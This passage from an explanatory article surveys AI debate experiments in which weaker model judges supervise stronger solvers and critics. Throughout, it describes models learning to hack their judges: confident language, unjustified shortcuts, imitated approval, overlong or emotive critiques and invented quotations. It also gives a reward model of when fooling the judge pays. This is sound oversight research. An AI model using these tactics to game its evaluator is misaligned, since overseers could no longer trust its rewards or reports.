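| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The first judge must have become better at using the arguments, because the blind judge did not improve. The blind judge could also have learned any pattern in the questions themselves, such as more cautious wording in the correct options. In the earlier formula, a blind accuracy of 67% gives a k, the share of answers the judge knows, of about 0.34. The judge's accuracy on the remaining questions, s, then rose from about 0.59 to 0.66.

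The control does not show that training the debaters helped. Each figure in the table averages over the same range of weaker and stronger debaters, so the rows only compare judges. The debaters became more persuasive during training, but Anthropic's researchers found no strong link between the debaters' persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy. When one debater was much more persuasive than its opponent, accuracy fell sharply, though less with the fully trained judge.

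### A judge trained on human verdicts

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues at NYU found that training debaters to win made the judge more accurate, a link that Anthropic's researchers had looked for. They used the same kind of reading task as Anthropic, but trained the judge first and kept it fixed while training the debaters.

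Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 Turbo was unsuitable as a judge. It was overconfident when asked for a probability, and it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time although the consultant was right only half the time. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on human verdicts from the studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. They also replaced its stated probabilities with the probability it assigned to each debater's name. These changes made the judge more accurate and better calibrated, meaning its confidence was closer to how often it was right. Because it learned from human verdicts, it is closer to a stand-in for human judges than the other judges in this section, but good calibration does not guarantee that it makes the same mistakes as people.

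The debater was a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. It first learned from transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then trained with a modified form of direct preference optimization (DPO). Standard DPO takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely, ignoring how much better it is. The modified version sets a target for how strongly the model should prefer one speech to the other,

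P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the judge's confidence in the debater's side after each speech, and γ was 7 for debate. If the judge's confidence is 0.70 after one speech and 0.50 after the other, the target is about 0.80. If it is 0.52 and 0.50, the target is about 0.53, so the model learns little from a near tie.

Each debater spoke twice. The researchers had the model write two versions of its speech at each turn and continued the debate from each version to a verdict. They scored an opening speech by the average result of the debates that followed from it, so a speech that sounded good but was easy to rebut should have scored poorly. This gave three pairs of speeches for each side of 1,252 questions, or 7,512 pairs, in each of two rounds of training.

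The fully trained debater won 67% of its matches against versions from other points in training, up from 31% for the initial version. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the initial one (p < 10⁻⁶), although the judge had not changed and the debater had never trained on the correct answers. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, but training them did not make the judge more accurate.

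The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the initial one, while the trained consultant tended to quote less and repeat itself. An untrained GPT-4o also judged the same models. The correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. Some of what the consultants learned seems to have worked only on the judge they trained against.

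The debaters' replies to each other added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading speeches from two consultants who never saw each other's arguments. It was as accurate after debates with one speech per side as after debates with two. The benefit of debate seems to have come mainly from showing the judge both sides' evidence together, and perhaps from training debaters against an opponent, which made unsupported claims less rewarding. The 2018 proposal relies on debaters exposing each other's errors, and this experiment gives little evidence for that mechanism.

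### Google DeepMind's 2026 study

The debaters in those experiments defended assigned answers to questions about a hidden story. In August 2026, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their team at Google DeepMind reported a training experiment in which the model chose its own answer and the judge could see the whole problem. The model being trained was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout.

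The problems were similar to those in American mathematics competitions. The researchers had the final answers but used them only to measure progress. The judge itself could solve 66.7% of the test problems. The model in training started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

They compared three kinds of training:

- In the baseline, one model, the solver, wrote a solution and the judge gave eight independent verdicts on it. The reward was the share of favourable verdicts, so six out of eight earned 0.75. This is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).
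- In debate, the model also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it before the judge voted. If the solver earned 0.75, the critic earned 0.25.
- As a benchmark, a third run rewarded the solver directly for matching the known answers.

The baseline improved at first. Then its reward kept rising while its solutions became less accurate. The researchers followed this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth. It is

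(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of incorrect solutions that it accepts and rejects. Perfect verdicts score 1, and verdicts unrelated to the truth score about 0.

The average reward can rise while the coefficient falls. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. The judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 incorrect ones, so the average reward is 0.72 and the coefficient is 0.61. Later in training, 70 solutions are still correct, but the judge accepts 68 of them and 27 of the incorrect ones. The average reward is now 0.95, and the coefficient has fallen to 0.15.

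In the real experiment, the judge's coefficient fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer in debate. Accuracy on the test problems peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% in debate and 77.3% in training on the true answers. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap between the baseline and training on the true answers.

The gain of two percentage points is modest. Brown-Cohen and Kenton put more weight on the finding that, after the peak, accuracy fell in the baseline but levelled off in debate. On tasks without known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training there. With debate, they would lose less accuracy by training too long.

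The comparison uses three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run on the true answers. The researchers counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. Debate training was also slower, because the researchers had to reduce the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of its usual value, and because only half of each batch trained the solver.

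As the baseline solver learned to hack the judge, it relied on confident language and unjustified shortcuts, and added text imitating approval from other participants. This imitated approval appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, the solver still took shortcuts but did not develop the same ways of hacking the judge.

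The team tried simpler remedies, but having the judge choose between two solutions led to faster hacking than in the baseline, and making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. In early trials, debate with a critic that did not learn did no better than the baseline, so the team concluded that the critic has to train along with the solver. Selecting stronger critiques added little in the Arcadia Alignment study, but the solver there did not learn during the experiment. This may explain the apparent conflict, since a fixed critic could be good enough against a fixed solver but fall behind one that keeps learning.

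### Critics that hack the judge

The critic can hack the judge too. In the team's early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long responses. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the accuracy of the solutions then collapsed. Their main results therefore depend on a penalty for critiques that exceed a word limit, which was 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. The critic could reason in private at any length, but the judge saw only the critique.

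The 100-word limit worked, but it may leave a critic unable to explain a subtle error. Even with the limit, the critic sometimes used bold type and capital letters, or quibbled over the wording of the problem. The team thinks current models will hack the judge in debate training unless something restricts them.

Instructions did not prevent this. One prompt told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, while another told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Under both prompts, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, but it learned to ignore the instruction and its peak accuracy was close to that of a normally prompted solver. A prompt that works well in the previous section's experiments may therefore make little difference after long training,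 because the reward determines what the model learns. The researchers call the solver test mild, since a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to change than one that was only told to.

Wells and colleagues (2026) saw critics hack the judge in a smaller experiment, reported in July. They used copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, as debaters and Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, with problems from MATH, an easier set of competition questions. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that the starting model could already solve most of these problems, and think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The solver became more accurate under every training method. Its final accuracy with debate was between its accuracy when trained without a critic and when trained on the true answers.

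The critic learned to condemn every solution in emotive language. In the longer of two debate formats, where the critic spoke last, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected more correct solutions. A second judge, as capable as the debaters, developed the same problem more slowly.

The solver kept improving even though the judge rejected so much correct work, because the training compared several attempts at the same problem and a solution only had to do better than the others. If a judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones, correct solutions still get more reward on average. A harsh judge can therefore train the solver as long as it rejects incorrect solutions more often than correct ones. Its verdicts would be nearly useless, however, for telling whether a particular solution was correct. The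 ranking of the methods is uncertain because the experiment used a single random seed per method and because Wells and colleagues put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for training without a critic.

Judges usually make the opposite mistake, approving wrong answers, when debaters have not trained against them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, approvals of wrong answers made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of the 20 combinations the researchers reviewed. A solver can exploit this tendency, while training a critic can make the judge reject too many correct answers.

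Honest critics may also have trouble persuading a judge. The Google DeepMind team trained one critic to classify solutions using the true answers, which it learned to do reasonably well. They rewarded another for leading the judge to the right verdict, and it improved only slowly. The judge may have tended to stick with its first assessment, or its verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from. Either way, making the critic more knowledgeable does not guarantee that the judge will judge more accurately.

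### Why the team wants a supervisor judge

Google DeepMind's judge is meant to stand in for an AI system, not a human non-expert. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current AI systems to reward the next generation during training, so they made the judge weaker than the solver to imitate the gap between generations. Many tasks have no automatic check, and a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too many for people to read at the speed training requires. In their plan, people write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol, but a model decides each debate.

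They also keep only the solver's first answer after training. The critic exists to make the reward more accurate, so they accept that it may lie, as long as the solver becomes more accurate and better aligned. A person who had to read the critique and decide whether to trust it would have more reason to care about its honesty.

The team did not try to match human verdicts, so its results are weak evidence about human judges. A person might ignore the critic's capital letters, or might be influenced by them more than Flash Lite was. The team warns that its judge and solver have similar designs and training data, and that people supervising a far more capable system might fail in different ways.

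### How the judge's knowledge affects the reward

We can use a simple model to see when hacking pays. Suppose a share p of the solver's answers are correct. The judge accepts correct answers with probability T and incorrect ones with probability F. The average reward is

pT + (1 − p)F.

The solver can increase its average reward by solving more problems or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Raising p by one percentage point adds T − F points to the average reward, while raising F by one point adds 1 − p. Making wrong answers more convincing therefore adds more reward per point of change whenever 1 − p is greater than T − F.

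Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, so 1 − p is 0.4. If the judge knows most of the answers, T might be 0.95 and F 0.05. Solving another 1% of the problems then adds 0.9 points to the reward, while making wrong answers 1% more convincing adds only 0.4. If the judge knows little and learns little from the debate, T might be 0.55 and F 0.45. Solving another 1% of the problems then adds only 0.1 points, while making wrong answers 1% more convincing still adds 0.4.

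Hacking can also reinforce itself. With T at 0.9 and F at 0.3, solving brings more reward at first. But if the solver's wrong answers become convincing enough to raise F above 0.5, hacking brings more reward from then on. The calculation assumes that both kinds of improvement are equally easy to learn, and hacking may be easier. When Brown-Cohen and Kenton's team trained on a fifth of the data, the solver's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific.

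Zhou trained a small Qwen model on its own verdicts about school mathematics, without a critic. When the model's reasoning was restricted so that only about 20% of its answers were correct, the share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When the model could reason freely and was right about 84% of the time, the gap between approval and accuracy was only 9 percentage points. The gap cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a more accurate solver has less room to exploit the judge.

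Making the judge write its own answer first worked far better here than it had with programs, where it helped only partly. After training, the judge approved 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the result, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to an answer first. Zhou then trained a new model using a judge that solved each problem before comparing answers. The hacking disappeared, and that judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

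However, the judge could solve 93% of these problems itself. Its success shows that a knowledgeable supervisor can give accurate rewards, but shows little about supervising a model on problems the supervisor can't solve.

Google DeepMind's judge was between these extremes, since it could solve about two thirds of the problems. The rules also made its own knowledge more important than the theory of debate requires. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and flawed reasoning can still lead to the right answer. So even when the critic found a real mistake, the judge might have had to solve the problem itself.

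The team tested a less capable judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The baseline solver hacked this judge sooner than the normal one. Adding one critique helped, and letting the solver reply to the critique helped more, making the solver nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique. In early tests, the reply hadn't helped the normal judge. So a judge that can't solve the problems is easier to exploit but has more to gain from debate.

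The transcripts were less encouraging, since the critic often invented quotations or accused the solver of misreading the question, and the solver answered in emphatic, accusatory language. This judge was also a poor model of a non-expert, because the researchers had weakened its reasoning as well as its ability to find the answer.

### Fixed and co-trained judges

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model trained strongly against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will eventually find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. One response is to keep training the judge to resist each new trick, as Anthropic's researchers did in 2023. Kirchner and colleagues also retrained their small verifier in rounds, and it became harder to fool.

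Both projects needed the correct answers to train the judge. Developers who have those answers can use them to reward the solver directly, as the Google DeepMind team did for its benchmark. A co-trained judge is useful only if what it learns carries over to questions without known answers. Anthropic's researchers proposed testing this by training the judge and debaters together on several tasks, then freezing the judge and continuing to train only the debaters on a new task. If the judge became reliable on the new task as the arguments improved, it would have learned something general about judging. The researchers needed more tasks before they could run this test.

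A fixed judge doesn't need correct answers to train on, and it makes results easier to interpret. Arnesen and colleagues could attribute their 4-point gain to better arguments because the judge didn't change during training. But a fixed judge can't learn from arguments that mislead it. Debate is meant to compensate by having the critic adapt to the solver. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think this should keep working as models improve, because the critic improves along with the solver. The judge still has to tell a sound critique from an empty one, and both 2026 experiments had trouble with this.

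Several fixed judges may be harder to fool than one, but training can still produce wrong answers that fool them all. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that a diverse jury could reduce the harm from systematic judging errors. Zhou tested a panel of three model families in training, without debate, and required all three to approve an answer. The share of wrong answers that the whole panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Wrong answers also fooled a fourth model, which had played no part in training, more often than before. The close agreement Arnesen and colleagues found between judges is therefore weak evidence that their debaters' arguments were sound.

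Training the judge on correct answers alongside the debaters would make its verdicts less like those of the people it stands in for. Keeping the judge fixed also fails, because the debaters soon write arguments unlike those in the human-judged debates used to train it. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on verdicts about human and GPT-4 debaters, and they suspected that it was sceptical of their untrained consultant partly because the writing was unfamiliar. A researcher could instead pause training at intervals, have people judge some of the newest debates, and update the judge on their verdicts. The judge could then learn which of the new tricks work on people, but the researcher would have to collect human verdicts throughout the run.
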